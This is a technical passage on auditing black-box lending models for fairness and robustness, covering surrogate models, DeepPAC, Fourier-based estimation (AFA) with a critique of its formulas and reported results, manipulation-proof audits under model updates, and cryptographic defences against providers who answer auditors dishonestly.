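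$$\big|r_\Gamma(\hat h)-r_\Gamma(h)\big|\;\le\;\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat h(x)\neq h(x)\big]+\Pr_{x\sim D,\;x'\sim\Gamma(x)}\big[\hat h(x')\neq h(x')\big].$$

The first term is the copy's error rate on ordinary applicants, and the second is its error rate on altered ones. A tolerance of 0.05 allows, for example, an error rate of 2.5% on each. Unlike the corresponding bound for the parity gap, this one does not depend on the size of the protected group.

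A surrogate can match the lender on every real applicant and still give a wrong estimate of robustness. Suppose the lender approves the 60% of applicants who have a steady job, but refuses any form with contradictory answers. The form contains four pairs of answers that always match for real people. A surrogate fitted to real applicants learns only the rule about jobs, because its training data contain no contradictions, yet it predicts every real decision correctly. Under the 5% rule, the surrogate's disagreement rate is 0.05, while the lender's is 0.23 because a third of the altered forms contain a contradiction and are refused.

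The auditor should therefore include altered applications both when fitting the copy and when checking it. The earlier check used 60 applicants from each group. Here the auditor can replace the two groups with 60 random applicants and altered versions of 60 others. If the copy fails the check, the auditor can use fresh pairs to correct its estimate, just as fresh applicants correct an estimate of the parity gap.

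An auditor can't use a copy of the model to certify that failures are rare unless the copy's own errors are at least as rare. Checking the copy's error rate takes about as many queries as testing the lender's model directly. The copy can still help the auditor choose which input alterations to try.

Li and colleagues fit a separate copy of the model around each input they examine, using only altered versions of that input. Their tool, DeepPAC, requires the model's scores. It fits a linear function to them, making the largest error on the sample, $\lambda$, as small as possible. The most harmful alteration for this function pushes each feature as far as permitted in the harmful direction. If the decision would stay the same under that alteration even with an error of $\lambda$, DeepPAC classifies the input as robust.

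For a yes/no decision with $d$ features, the basic version needs

$$K\ge\frac{2}{\gamma}\Big(\ln\frac1\delta+d+2\Big)$$

queries to ensure, with confidence $1-\delta$, that the linear function is off by more than $\lambda$ on at most a share $\gamma$ of alterations. With 20 features, a share of 1% and 95% confidence, that is 5,000 queries for a single applicant. Trying every change of up to three yes/no answers takes about a quarter as many.

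The formal guarantee is also modest, because harmful alterations may lie within the exempted 1%. If 299 random alterations all left the decision unchanged, the labels alone would establish equally well that at most 1% reverse it. The extra queries provide a good guess about the worst case. On the digit classifiers, DeepPAC's estimate of the largest safe perturbation mostly fell between a proven lower limit and the size at which an attack succeeded.

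DeepPAC's guesses can also expose real failures. Li and colleagues tested DeepPAC on Baidu's commercial image-recognition service, using a picture of a dandelion. After 49,600 queries, the tool could not certify the image as robust, but its linear function suggested an alteration that might change the answer. When they submitted the altered picture, the service's top label changed from "dandelion" to "sky". An auditor could use the method to investigate one disputed loan decision, but repeating it for hundreds of applicants to estimate an average would be wasteful.

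### When a better application never hurts

An auditor who knows something about the model's structure can sometimes use fewer queries. A model is *monotone* if improving an answer, such as from "no steady job" to "steady job", never turns an approval into a refusal. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2019), in *Approximating the noise sensitivity of a monotone Boolean function*, study the disagreement rate of such models when every combination of yes/no features is equally likely and each feature flips with probability $\nu$. Theorists call this rate *noise sensitivity*.

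For arbitrary models, estimating a disagreement rate $r$ to within, say, 10% of its own value takes on the order of $1/r$ pairs. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that, in a wide range of cases, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For monotone models they need fewer queries, because one query can determine the effect of several changes. If the auditor worsens an applicant's answers one after another, the lender's decision can change at most once, from approval to refusal. If the decision is the same at the start and the end, no step changed it. If it differs, binary search finds the step that changed it.

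Their algorithm uses such chains to find single changes that reverse a decision. It then simulates the rest of the random alteration around each one, including the improvements, to see how often the applicant ends up approved again. With $d$ features, its cost relative to pair sampling is on the order of

$$\nu\sqrt d\,\log^{1.5}d.$$

The saving is largest when $\nu=1/d$, meaning one feature flips on average. It is a factor of about $\sqrt d$, ignoring the logarithm, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that little improvement is possible in this case. The saving shrinks as $\nu$ grows and disappears as $\nu$ approaches $1/\sqrt d$.

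The lender's auditor gains nothing from this algorithm. With 20 features and a flipping probability of 5%, the expression is about 1.2 before the constants are included. The constants are so large that the prescribed chains would be less than one step long even with a million features. Real applicants are also not spread evenly over all combinations of answers.

Monotonicity is far more useful for the worst case. Suppose a refused applicant could misstate any of five answers. The auditor would have to try all 31 combinations of changes on an arbitrary model, but if the model is monotone, the auditor can set all five answers to their most favourable values and send one query. If the lender still refuses, no combination of those changes would have helped.

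However, lenders' models are not always monotone. A model that treats a high income without a steady job as a sign of fraud may refuse an applicant for reporting more income. The auditor can look for such cases by changing one answer on a refused application to a worse one and resubmitting it. A single approval shows that the model is not monotone, but monotonicity remains unproven even after many refusals.

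## Estimating fairness and robustness through Fourier coefficients

Ajarra and colleagues designed the Active Fourier Auditor (AFA) to estimate the disagreement rate, individual fairness and the parity gap from one set of queries. AFA treats the target model as a sum of simple patterns and looks only for the largest ones. The auditor doesn't need to know the model class or fully rebuild the model.

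### Writing a model as a sum of products

Suppose the auditor writes each yes as $+1$ and each no as $-1$, both for the features and for the lender's decisions. For any set $S$ of features, let $\chi_S(x)$ be the product of the features in $S$, with $\chi_\emptyset=1$ for the empty set. Every yes/no model is then a sum of such products in exactly one way:

$$h(x)=\sum_{S}\hat h(S)\,\chi_S(x),\qquad \hat h(S)=\mathbb E\big[h(x)\,\chi_S(x)\big].$$

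The numbers $\hat h(S)$ are the *Fourier coefficients*. The average in the second formula treats all combinations of features as equally likely. Each coefficient also equals $2\Pr[h(x)=\chi_S(x)]-1$ (Rubinfeld and Peng, 2026, *Lecture 18*, course notes). A coefficient of 0.5 therefore means that the model's answer equals the product $\chi_S(x)$ on 75% of inputs, and a coefficient of zero means that the two are equal on half of inputs.

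Take a lender that approves anyone with at least two favourable answers out of three. Its model is the majority of three features:

$$h(x)=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3)-\tfrac12\,x_1x_2x_3.$$

The decision equals $x_1$ for six of the eight possible applicants, which gives a coefficient of 0.5. It equals $x_1x_2x_3$ for only two of them, which gives $-0.5$. The squares of the four coefficients add up to 1. By Parseval's theorem, this is true of every yes/no model, so we can think of $\hat h(S)^2$ as the share of the model that belongs to $S$. This share is called the *weight* of $S$.

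If $x_1=-1$ marks the protected group, this lender approves a quarter of the group and three quarters of everyone else. The parity gap is 0.5, the same as the coefficient of $x_1$. The two are equal for every model, as long as all combinations of features are equally likely.

The disagreement rate depends on all the coefficients. Suppose a random alteration $x'$ flips each feature with probability $s$, and let $\rho=1-2s$. One feature multiplied by its altered version averages $\rho$, so a product of $|S|$ features multiplied by its altered version averages $\rho^{|S|}$. Terms that combine two different sets average zero. Since $h(x)h(x')$ is $1$ when the two answers agree and $-1$ when they differ, the disagreement rate is

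$$r=\frac{1-\mathbb E[h(x)h(x')]}{2}=\frac12\Big(1-\sum_S\rho^{|S|}\,\hat h(S)^2\Big).$$

For the majority of three and a flipping probability of 0.1, $\rho$ is 0.8. The sum is $3\times0.25\times0.8+0.25\times0.512=0.728$, and the disagreement rate is 0.136.

For individual fairness, the auditor may want to alter only the features that should not affect the outcome. The exponent then counts only the features in $S$ that can change. If only $x_3$ can flip, again with probability 0.1, the sum is 0.9 and the rate is 0.05. A direct calculation gives the same rate, since $x_3$ determines the outcome for half of all applicants and flips one time in ten, and $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$.

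An auditor who has the coefficients can estimate robustness for a different flipping probability, or fairness for a different protected feature, without sending another query. The coefficients can also reveal patterns that don't show up in the parity gap. Suppose a lender approves only homeowners in one group and only non-owners in the other. If half of each group owns a home, both groups have the same approval rate, but the coefficient of group membership times home ownership is 1 or $-1$.

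Real applicants are not spread evenly over all combinations of features, and their features are correlated. Ajarra and colleagues therefore adjust the products to the population using the standard Gram–Schmidt process, which goes through the sets of features in a fixed order and subtracts from each product whatever the earlier ones predict. The slides for an earlier version, *Active Fourier Verifier* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2023), give the order as the empty set, $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$, $\{1,2\}$, $\{3\}$ and so on. The coefficients depend on both the population and the order.

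### Searching for the large coefficients

A model with 20 yes/no features has 1,048,576 coefficients, one for each set of features. AFA looks for the large ones with a search that Goldreich and Levin published in 1989 for use in cryptography, and that Kushilevitz and Mansour soon adapted to learning. It works as follows:

1. Put all sets of features into one bucket. The bucket's weight, meaning the sum of the squared coefficients in it, is 1.
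2. Split the bucket into the sets that contain the first feature and the sets that do not.
3. Estimate the weight of each new bucket and discard those that are too light to contain a large coefficient.
4. Split the remaining buckets by the next feature, and continue until each bucket contains a single set.

If the lender bases its decisions only on home ownership, one of the two buckets at each step has weight 1 and the other has weight 0. The auditor finds the right set among a million after estimating 40 weights.

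In general, several buckets can survive each step, but their number is limited. In Rubinfeld and Peng's version, the auditor chooses a cutoff $\theta$ for the coefficients, estimates each bucket's weight to within $\theta^2/4$, and discards any bucket whose estimate is below $3\theta^2/4$. Every surviving bucket then has a true weight of at least $\theta^2/2$. Since the weights add up to 1, at most $2/\theta^2$ buckets survive a step, or 200 with a cutoff of 0.1.

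The auditor can estimate a bucket's weight without knowing any of the coefficients in it. After $k$ splits, the auditor draws one set of random answers for the last $n-k$ features and two independent sets for the first $k$. Combining them gives two applicants with the same answers for the last $n-k$ features. The auditor queries the model on both applicants and multiplies the two decisions together. All the sets in the bucket contain the same features from the first $k$, and the auditor also multiplies in both applicants' answers for those features. The average of this product over many such pairs estimates the bucket's weight.

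The majority of three shows why this works. The bucket of sets that contain $x_1$ has weight $0.25+0.25=0.5$. The two applicants share $x_2$ and $x_3$ but have independent values of $x_1$. Half the time, $x_2$ and $x_3$ differ, so $x_1$ decides each outcome, and multiplying each decision by the applicant's own $x_1$ gives 1. The other half of the time, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are equal and settle both decisions, so the product reduces to that of two independent values of $x_1$, which averages zero. The overall average is 0.5, which equals the bucket's weight.

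These estimates take many queries because each weight is a sum of squared coefficients. With a cutoff of 0.1, the auditor must estimate each weight to within 0.0025. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 1.2 million pairs, or 2.4 million queries, for a single bucket at 95% confidence. The auditor can reuse these queries for the other buckets at that step but needs new ones for the next step. Pair sampling would take 738 pairs to estimate the disagreement rate itself to within 0.05.

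If a lender's model has 20 features, the auditor does not need the search. About 14,000 random queries are enough to estimate all 1,048,576 coefficients simultaneously to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, and an ordinary computer can do the arithmetic. The search is useful when there are too many sets of features to go through one by one. It has to use chosen inputs because, as Rubinfeld and Peng note, nobody knows an efficient way to find the large coefficients from random inputs alone.

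Many of those inputs describe invented people, so the auditor cannot estimate the bucket weights if the lender's form rejects implausible applications. Yet the published description of AFA begins with inputs drawn from the data-generating distribution, which here means real applicants. Few pairs in a sample of real applicants will match on, say, all of their last 15 answers. The derivation of the weights also requires the first answers to be independent of the last ones, which real people's answers are not.

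### What the experiments found

Ajarra and colleagues tested AFA on the COMPAS, student performance and drug consumption datasets, with three types of model for each. They compared it with uniform random sampling and with CAL, which learns a model from a known class. The table gives the average error in the parity gap over ten runs, first for random sampling and then for AFA.

| Data | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
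|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.077 / 0.006 | 0.225 / 0.147 | 0.077 / 0.006 |
| Student | 0.132 / 0.030 | 0.225 / 0.147 | 0.077 / 0.006 |
| Drug | 0.254 / 0.220 | 0.116 / 0.040 | 0.127 / 0.120 |

AFA had the lower error in all nine cases. CAL could run in only one of them, the logistic regression for COMPAS, where its best variant had an error of 0.312. AFA was also faster than CAL, though slower than random sampling.

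The table probably contains a copying mistake. With both methods, the neural network and the random forest have the same errors on COMPAS as on Student, to three decimal places, and two unrelated datasets are unlikely to produce four identical errors. At most seven of the nine comparisons are therefore informative.

The table's errors for random sampling are also too large. In a plot for COMPAS, Ajarra and colleagues used budgets of 200 to 1,000 queries. For a yes/no model, even 200 queries split equally between two groups should give an average error of at most about 0.056, and every random-sampling error in the table is above that. One would expect an average error of 0.225 from about six people per group.

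Later work by two of the same researchers supports this. For their January 2026 paper on model updates, Ajarra and Basu audited logistic-regression models for COMPAS and Student from 1,000 randomly drawn, labelled cases. Their estimates of the parity gap were off by 0.023 and 0.008, about what sampling theory predicts. CAL's error of 0.312 is also surprising, because it was four times that of random sampling even though CAL relies on knowing the model class.

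For robustness and individual fairness, Ajarra and colleagues used only the logistic regression for COMPAS, with 1,000 samples.

| Chance of flipping each feature | Robustness, sampling | Robustness, AFA | Individual fairness, sampling | Individual fairness, AFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| 35% | 0.333 | 0.078 | 0.309 | 0.047 |
| 32.5% | 0.299 | 0.139 | 0.248 | 0.092 |

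The sampling errors of around 0.3 are again too large to be due to chance, since 500 pairs should give an average error of at most 0.018. The population mismatch suggested earlier could explain a large error, but it does not easily explain why the error rises tenfold when the flipping probability falls from 37.5% to 35%, a change that should barely affect either value.

Properly done pair sampling would have been more accurate than AFA in most of these tests. Its error with 500 pairs should be 0.018, and AFA's four errors at the two lower flipping probabilities are 2.6 to 8 times that. If AFA's errors refer to the sum $\sum_S\rho^{|S|}\hat h(S)^2$ rather than the disagreement rate, its errors in the rate are half as large, but all four are still above 0.018.

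### Errors in the formulas

Some of AFA's published formulas are wrong. The evidence below comes from hand calculations on small examples, not from corrections by the researchers. The AAAI version has the same formulas and query counts as Ajarra and colleagues' October 2024 preprint, whose public record still listed only the original version in February 2026.

The simplest error is in the formula for robustness. Ajarra and colleagues define robustness as the disagreement rate but set it equal to $\sum_S\rho^{|S|}\hat h(S)^2$, when they should also have subtracted this sum from 1 and halved the result. For the majority of three, their formula gives 0.728 instead of 0.136. For a lender that approves everyone, it gives 1 instead of 0, even though no alteration changes the decision. An auditor who notices the error can easily correct it.

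Even the corrected formula is valid only if all combinations of features are equally likely. Suppose the lender decides on home ownership alone, and 90% of applicants own a home. Flipping each feature with probability 0.1 changes exactly 10% of decisions. With products adjusted to this population, the coefficient of the empty set is 0.8 and the coefficient of home ownership is 0.6. The sum is $0.64+0.8\times0.36=0.928$, which gives a disagreement rate of 0.036. That is the rate for a different alteration, one that replaces the applicant's answer about home ownership with a random applicant's answer with probability 0.2.

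#### The number of queries

Ajarra and colleagues state that AFA needs on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ queries for robustness and individual fairness, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for random sampling, and offer this as an explanation of their experimental results. Their proof combines two samples of sizes $m_1$ and $m_2$ into $m_1m_2$ products and applies Hoeffding's inequality as if these products were independent. The products are dependent because each answer appears in many of them.

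Suppose the auditor wants to estimate the square of a coefficient of 0.5 from two samples of 100 queries. Multiplying each result from the first sample by each result from the second gives 10,000 products, with an expected average of 0.25. Their average equals the first sample's average times the second's, and its typical error is 0.062. If the products were independent, the error would be about 0.010, but they all reuse the same 200 answers.

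In general, the number of queries has to grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Suppose again that a lender decides every possible application in advance by tossing biased coins. On a form with 20 features, each flipped with probability 0.1, its disagreement rate is about 0.37 if it approves 70% of applicants and 0.28 if it approves 80%. An auditor can only tell such lenders apart by estimating their approval rates, which takes more answers the closer the rates are. The 2023 slides did give a bound that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

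The bound in the 2024 paper also contains the factor $1-4c$, where $c$ is the sum of $\rho^{|S|}$ over the sets missing from AFA's list. If the empty set is missing because its coefficient is too small, as it is for the majority of three, it alone contributes 1 to $c$, and the formula gives a negative number of queries.

#### The parity gap

For the parity gap, Ajarra and colleagues do not simply read off the coefficient of the protected feature $A$. They give the gap $X$ as a solution of

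$$\alpha(1-\alpha)X^2-\hat h(\emptyset)(1-2\alpha)X-\sum_{S\ni A}\hat h(S)^2-\frac{1-\hat h(\emptyset)^2}{2}=0,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of people with $x_A=1$. In the majority example, $\alpha$ is one half, $\hat h(\emptyset)$ is zero and the sum is 0.5. The equation then reduces to $X^2/4=1$ and gives a gap of 2, although no gap can exceed 1.

Part of the trouble is a missing factor of 2 and a wrong sign. The correct equation is

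$$2\alpha(1-\alpha)X^2-\hat h(\emptyset)(1-2\alpha)X+\frac{1-\hat h(\emptyset)^2}{2}=I,$$

where $I$ is the probability that two people drawn independently, one from each group, get different decisions. In the majority example $I$ is 0.625, which gives the right gap of 0.5. But Ajarra and colleagues use $\sum_{S\ni A}\hat h(S)^2$ in place of $I$. That sum is the probability that the decision changes when one person's group membership flips and everything else stays the same. It is 0.5 in the example, and the corrected equation then gives a gap of zero.

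The mistake seems to be left over from the earlier version. In the 2023 slides, Ajarra and colleagues measured group fairness by flipping membership, assuming that this leaves the population unchanged. In the 2024 paper, they rejected flipping because the altered person may not resemble any real one, but they kept the sum that goes with flipping.

These quantities do not determine the gap. Suppose one lender approves everyone outside the protected group and nobody in it, so that $h(x)=x_1$. Another approves home owners outside the group and non-owners inside it, so that $h(x)=x_1x_2$. If all combinations of group membership and home ownership are equally likely, both lenders have the same $\alpha$, $\hat h(\emptyset)$ and sum, but the first has a gap of 1 and the second has a gap of 0.

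The correct formula is simpler. If group membership comes first among the features in the Gram–Schmidt order, then for any $\alpha$

$$\mu(h)=\frac{\hat h(\{A\})}{2\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}.$$

With a protected group of 10%, the auditor divides the coefficient by 0.6 to get the gap. A gap of 0.12 therefore corresponds to a coefficient of 0.072. A search with a cutoff of 0.1 could discard that coefficient, so the auditor should estimate it separately.

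The coefficient of group membership depends on the order of the features. Suppose the lender decides on postcode alone, and postcode is correlated with membership. If postcode comes before membership in the order, the process removes from membership everything that postcode predicts. The coefficient of membership is then exactly zero, however large the gap between groups.

Estimating the coefficient takes no fewer queries than direct sampling. If the lender approves half of each group, an auditor who queries random applicants and uses the coefficient needs about 4,270 answers to estimate the gap to within 0.05. Direct sampling needs as many with random applicants, and far fewer with equal samples from the two groups. Ajarra and colleagues' bound for group fairness, on the order of $(1/\varepsilon^2)\log(4/\delta)$, depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ in the same way as the bound for direct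 sampling.

### When every coefficient is small

AFA's most serious weakness is that it relies on finding large coefficients, and a model has none if it depends on many features that each matter only a little. This would be a problem even if all the formulas were correct.

O'Donnell (2021), in *Majority and threshold functions*, gives the coefficients of the majority of $n$ features exactly, for odd $n$. They are zero for sets of even size, and the largest, which include those of the single features, are

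$$\frac{2}{2^n}\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}.$$

For a majority vote over 1,001 features, the largest Fourier coefficients are about 0.025, so a search with a cutoff of 0.1 finds none of them, even though the rule is simple. If each feature flips with probability 0.1, the true rate at which the model's answers to the original and altered inputs disagree is about 0.20. But because the search found no coefficients, the sum used in the estimate is zero and the estimated rate is 0.5, the same as if the two answers were unrelated.

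Lowering the cutoff to 0.025 would let the search find the single features, but by the same calculation as before, it would take roughly 600 billion queries, while pair sampling would still need 738 pairs.

The same failure can happen with the lender's 20 features. Ajarra and colleagues set $\varepsilon=\tau^2/4$, so a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 means a cutoff $\tau$ of about 0.45. Suppose the lender approves anyone with favourable answers on at least 8 of 15 particular features. No coefficient is larger than 0.21, so the list is empty and the estimate is again 0.5, while the true disagreement rate under the 5% flipping rule is 0.117.

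The auditor can detect this failure, because the squares of all the coefficients must add up to 1. If the squares of the coefficients on the list add up to 0.3, the squares of the missing ones add up to 0.7. The published algorithm adds up the coefficients it has found without making this check.

The missing weight also limits how wrong the estimate can be. The coefficient of the empty set is twice the approval rate minus 1, so the auditor can estimate it directly. Every other set contains between 1 and 20 features. Under the 5% rule, $\rho$ is 0.9, so each unit of missing weight adds between $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, and 0.9 to the sum. If the auditor has found nothing, the disagreement rate could be between 0.05 and 0.44. To get the midpoint of this range within 0.05 of the true rate, the auditor must find about three quarters of the weight.

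O'Donnell proves that in a linear model, the coefficients of the empty set and the single features always carry at least half of the weight. They carry about 64% when the model takes a majority vote over many features. The lender's model has only 21 of these coefficients, and the auditor can estimate them from random inputs without any search. However, half of the weight is not enough to guarantee the tolerance.

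### How much of the model the coefficients reveal

Ajarra and colleagues describe AFA as estimation without reconstruction, meaning that the auditor does not recover the whole model. But Kushilevitz and Mansour used the same search to learn models, and their method can recover a decision tree exactly. If the tree classifies each applicant using at most $d$ questions, every nonzero coefficient has a magnitude of at least $2^{-d}$. With three questions, a cutoff of one eighth finds all the nonzero coefficients. The coefficients are also whole multiples of $2^{-d}$, so the auditor can remove small estimation errors by rounding.

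For other models, the list gives an approximate copy. The auditor multiplies each product on the list by its coefficient, adds up the results, and predicts an approval whenever the total $g(x)$ is positive. If the list has total weight $W$ and the coefficients are exact, the average of $(h(x)-g(x))^2$ over all inputs is $1-W$. This squared difference is at least 1 wherever the copy is wrong, because $g(x)$ is then zero or has the opposite sign to $h(x)$. The copy is therefore wrong on at most a fraction $1-W$ of inputs.

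An auditor who has found three quarters of the Fourier weight, as the robustness estimate may require, can thus predict at least 75% of the lender's decisions on randomly completed forms. These predictions may be less accurate for real applicants. AFA lists squared coefficients, which lack the signs, but a few hundred random queries can usually determine the sign of a coefficient with magnitude 0.1 or more. In the 2023 slides, Ajarra and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm allows an "adversarial reconstruction" of part of the target model.

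By Chow's theorem, which O'Donnell also proves, the coefficients of the empty set and the single features determine a linear model uniquely among all yes/no models. If all combinations of features are equally likely, these coefficients amount to the overall approval rate and the parity gap on each feature. A lender whose linear model uses 20 features would therefore disclose every decision the model makes by publishing these 21 numbers exactly. Estimates with an error of 0.05 would still leave many models possible.

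Estimating the parity gap on one protected feature requires only one Fourier coefficient, which reveals little about individual decisions, but direct sampling estimates the gap just as well. To estimate robustness, the auditor has to find most of the model's Fourier weight, which produces a partial copy of the model. The auditor can then use this copy like any other surrogate and correct its disagreement rate using fresh pairs of real and altered applicants.

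## What the estimate guarantees if the model changes or the provider is dishonest

Every estimate so far describes the model that answered the queries, which may not be the model that decides real applications. The lender may replace its model after the audit, so even genuine answers may be out of date. It may also have answered the auditor differently from its customers, in which case the answers are not evidence about the model used for customers.

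### Replacing the model after the audit

Yan and Zhang consider a lender that switches to another model but keeps every answer it gave in the audit, so repeating the queries would reveal nothing. Let $S$ be the set of queried applicants. An estimate $\hat\mu$ is *manipulation-proof* if

$$\max_{h'\in\mathcal H:\;h'(S)=h(S)}|\mu(h')-\hat\mu|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $h'(S)=h(S)$ means that the two models agree on everyone in $S$. The models in this maximum are the version space, so the midpoint of their gaps is manipulation-proof once the property range is at most $2\varepsilon$. If the auditor later repeats the queries and gets the same answers, the gap is still within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate, whichever member of the class the lender now uses. This assumes that the population of applicants has not changed.

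One of Yan and Zhang's examples shows how many queries this guarantee can require. A lender refuses everyone outside the protected group, so the size of the gap equals the protected group's approval rate. Protected applicants come in $n$ equally common types, and the lender may treat each type however it likes. For any $n$, 24 random queries are enough to estimate the approval rate to within 0.25 with 90% confidence.

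If all 24 answers are refusals, the auditor reports a gap near zero. The lender could then approve every unqueried type without changing any of those answers. With a million types, this would raise the gap to almost 1. As in the earlier example of 100,000 protected applicants, the property range equals the unqueried share. To reduce the range to 0.5, the auditor has to query half of the types, or 500,000.

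Direct sampling lacks the guarantee because its 90% confidence applies only to a model that the lender fixed before the auditor drew the queries. Once the lender has seen the queries, it can tailor a replacement model to them. A fresh random sample would expose the change, but the auditor would have to run a new audit each time.

If the auditor knows the hypothesis class, the guarantee requires few queries, because each answer restricts how the lender can treat people the auditor never queried. With a single income threshold and a million income levels, five queries determined the gap to within 0.05. The lender could still choose among about 31,000 thresholds, but all of them have nearly the same gap.

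Random queries can also provide the guarantee if the auditor uses the class to interpret them. By the earlier formula for learning a model, 11,200 random queries are enough to eliminate, with 95% confidence, every linear rule on the lender's 20 features whose gap differs from the lender's by more than 0.05. The remaining gaps span at most 0.10, so their midpoint is manipulation-proof. Without the class, the auditor would have to query most of the million possible applicants. The guarantee does not hold if the lender switches to a model outside the class, such as a neural network.

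### Updates that keep certain Fourier coefficients

Ajarra and colleagues object that this definition overlooks many harmless replacements. A new model may disagree with the old one about many of the audited applicants and still have the same gap. Their own version of manipulation-proofness, for the Fourier method AFA, is based on the set of models that have the same coefficients as the lender's model for the empty set and for every set that contains the protected feature. With 20 features, the other 524,287 coefficients may change.

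If all combinations of features are equally likely, this requires the lender to keep its decisions wherever group membership makes the difference between approval and refusal. Elsewhere, it can redistribute approvals freely, as long as it treats both groups alike and keeps the total number the same. The number of permitted updates is therefore enormous if the lender ignores group membership and zero if it decides on membership alone, although Ajarra and colleagues give the size of the set as $2^{n-2}$ for $n$ features, whatever the model.

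AFA's version and Yan and Zhang's protect against different things. AFA's describes updates that would be harmless, but the audit does not make the lender choose one of them. The lender's new model can give the same answer to every audit query and still not be one of these updates, because a few thousand answers do not determine the coefficients exactly. To find out whether the gap has changed, the auditor would have to estimate it again on the new model.

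### Updates that the lender announces

Ajarra and Basu make a related objection in their paper on model updates, a version of which appeared at AISTATS 2026 as *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates*. They argue that if a manipulation-proof audit takes about as many queries as learning the model, a lender that must keep all those answers the same can hardly update its model.

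In their framework, the lender tells the auditor which class of models $\mathcal F$ it plans to move to, such as neural networks. The auditor has a random sample of applicants with the old model's decisions, and needs to know nothing about the old model's form. In *weak auditing*, the auditor looks for one model in the new class whose gap matches the old one as closely as the class allows. In *strong auditing*, the auditor looks for all the models that preserve the gap, which make up the *prospect class*:

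$$\mathcal P(\mathcal F,\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\;|\mu(f)-\mu(f^*)|\le\varepsilon\},$$

where $f^*$ is the model in $\mathcal F$ whose gap is closest to the old model's.

Membership in this set guarantees only the gap. If an update lowers the two groups' approval rates from 62% and 50% to 32% and 20%, the gap is still 0.12, but the lender now fails the four-fifths rule.

For a finite class, Ajarra and Basu prove that on the order of $(1/\varepsilon^2)\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$ labelled applicants are enough for weak auditing. For infinite classes they introduce the *SP dimension*, named after statistical parity. It resembles the VC dimension but counts patterns of decisions as one if they give the same gap between the groups' approval rates. For two applicants from one group and one from the other, linear rules on two features can produce all eight patterns of approvals and refusals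 but only five different gaps, from $-1$ to $1$ in steps of one half. The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of five, about 2.3, while the VC dimension is 3.

Weak auditing needs at least on the order of $\mathrm{SP}(\mathcal F)/\varepsilon^2$ labelled applicants, and this number times a logarithmic factor is enough. Ajarra and Basu also prove that a class with infinite VC dimension is neither weakly nor strongly auditable.

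These bounds are less discouraging for an auditor who has a large pool of applicants. The auditor can compute the candidate models' gaps on the pool without the lender's help. The auditor needs the lender's answers only to estimate the old model's gap, which takes 2,952 queries by direct sampling, however large the new class is.

In experiments on COMPAS and student data, Ajarra and Basu replaced a logistic regression with neural networks or random forests. They drew a finite number of candidate models and estimated what share of them preserved the gap. With 1,000 labelled cases, their estimate was within 0.005 of the true share. But the share depends on how they drew the candidates, so it does not measure how much freedom the lender has.

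The framework assumes that the lender names the new class truthfully and then uses a model from the prospect class. The auditor can test the new model's gap with another 2,952 queries, without needing the class or the prospect class. The framework is therefore most useful to a lender that wants to know in advance which updates are acceptable.

### Answers meant only for the auditor

None of these guarantees helps if the lender lets the auditor query one model and uses another for its customers. Direct sampling would then give a valid confidence interval for the wrong model, and a surrogate would imitate the wrong model.

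A dishonest provider can manipulate an audit because regulators often announce audits in advance or send queries that providers can recognise. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the searches that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements and removed what those searches would turn up, instead of filtering scams systematically.

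Altering a small number of answers can change the result of an audit. If the lender's gap is 0.12 and the limit is 0.05, altering 104 of 2,952 answers could bring the measured gap down to the limit, according to Godinot and colleagues' formula.

An auditor may be able to detect a dishonest provider if its answers do not look like those of an honest model. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, analyse an auditor who starts with a set of models that an honest provider might plausibly use. They prove that this gives no protection if the provider knows the set and the set contains a fair model, because the provider can answer as the fair model would. The result applies when the auditor's set is a hypothesis class that the provider disclosed.

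An auditor can use cases whose correct answers it knows and the provider does not to help detect dishonesty. If the provider's answers contain more mistakes than an honest model would make, the auditor has grounds for suspicion. The chance of detection depends on how accurate honest models are and on the size of the gap between groups in the correct answers. If there is no such gap, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this test has no chance of detecting a provider that makes the smallest changes needed to look fair. Their calculation assumes that all plausible models are equally likely.

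The researchers tested the idea on US census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities. Altered answers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. They then allowed only alterations that would escape detection, and increased the number of cases from 100 to as many as 5,000. The gap a provider could hide fell to zero in only one of the four settings shown, recognising smiles. Honest models differ little in accuracy on that task, so the auditor can set a strict threshold. A lender's auditor would have trouble collecting such cases, because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid.

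### Hiding which records the auditor reads

Godinot and colleagues, whose paper appeared in August 2026, prevent the provider from finding out which answers matter:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate records.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, which commits it to those answers without revealing them.
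3. The auditor draws a random sample of the records and retrieves the answers by *private information retrieval*, a technique for reading an entry in a database without revealing which one.

To retrieve an answer, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position of the wanted entry and 0s everywhere else. The provider multiplies its table by this list without decrypting it and returns the encrypted result, which only the auditor can read.

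Retrieval is fast for a model like the lender's. A table of 128 KiB can hold a yes or no for each of the 1,048,576 possible applicants. In Godinot and colleagues' timings, one retrieval from a table that size took about 1.1 milliseconds, so 2,952 would take just over three seconds. With a table of 8 GiB, each retrieval took 3.6 seconds. The provider can leave its model unchanged but must run it on every candidate record.

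The auditor also needs some check records, whose true answers it has obtained independently, for instance through the provider's public service. If the provider has altered a share $s$ of its answers, and each of $k$ check records goes unrecognised with probability $q$, the auditor detects the alteration with probability

$$1-(1-qs)^k.$$

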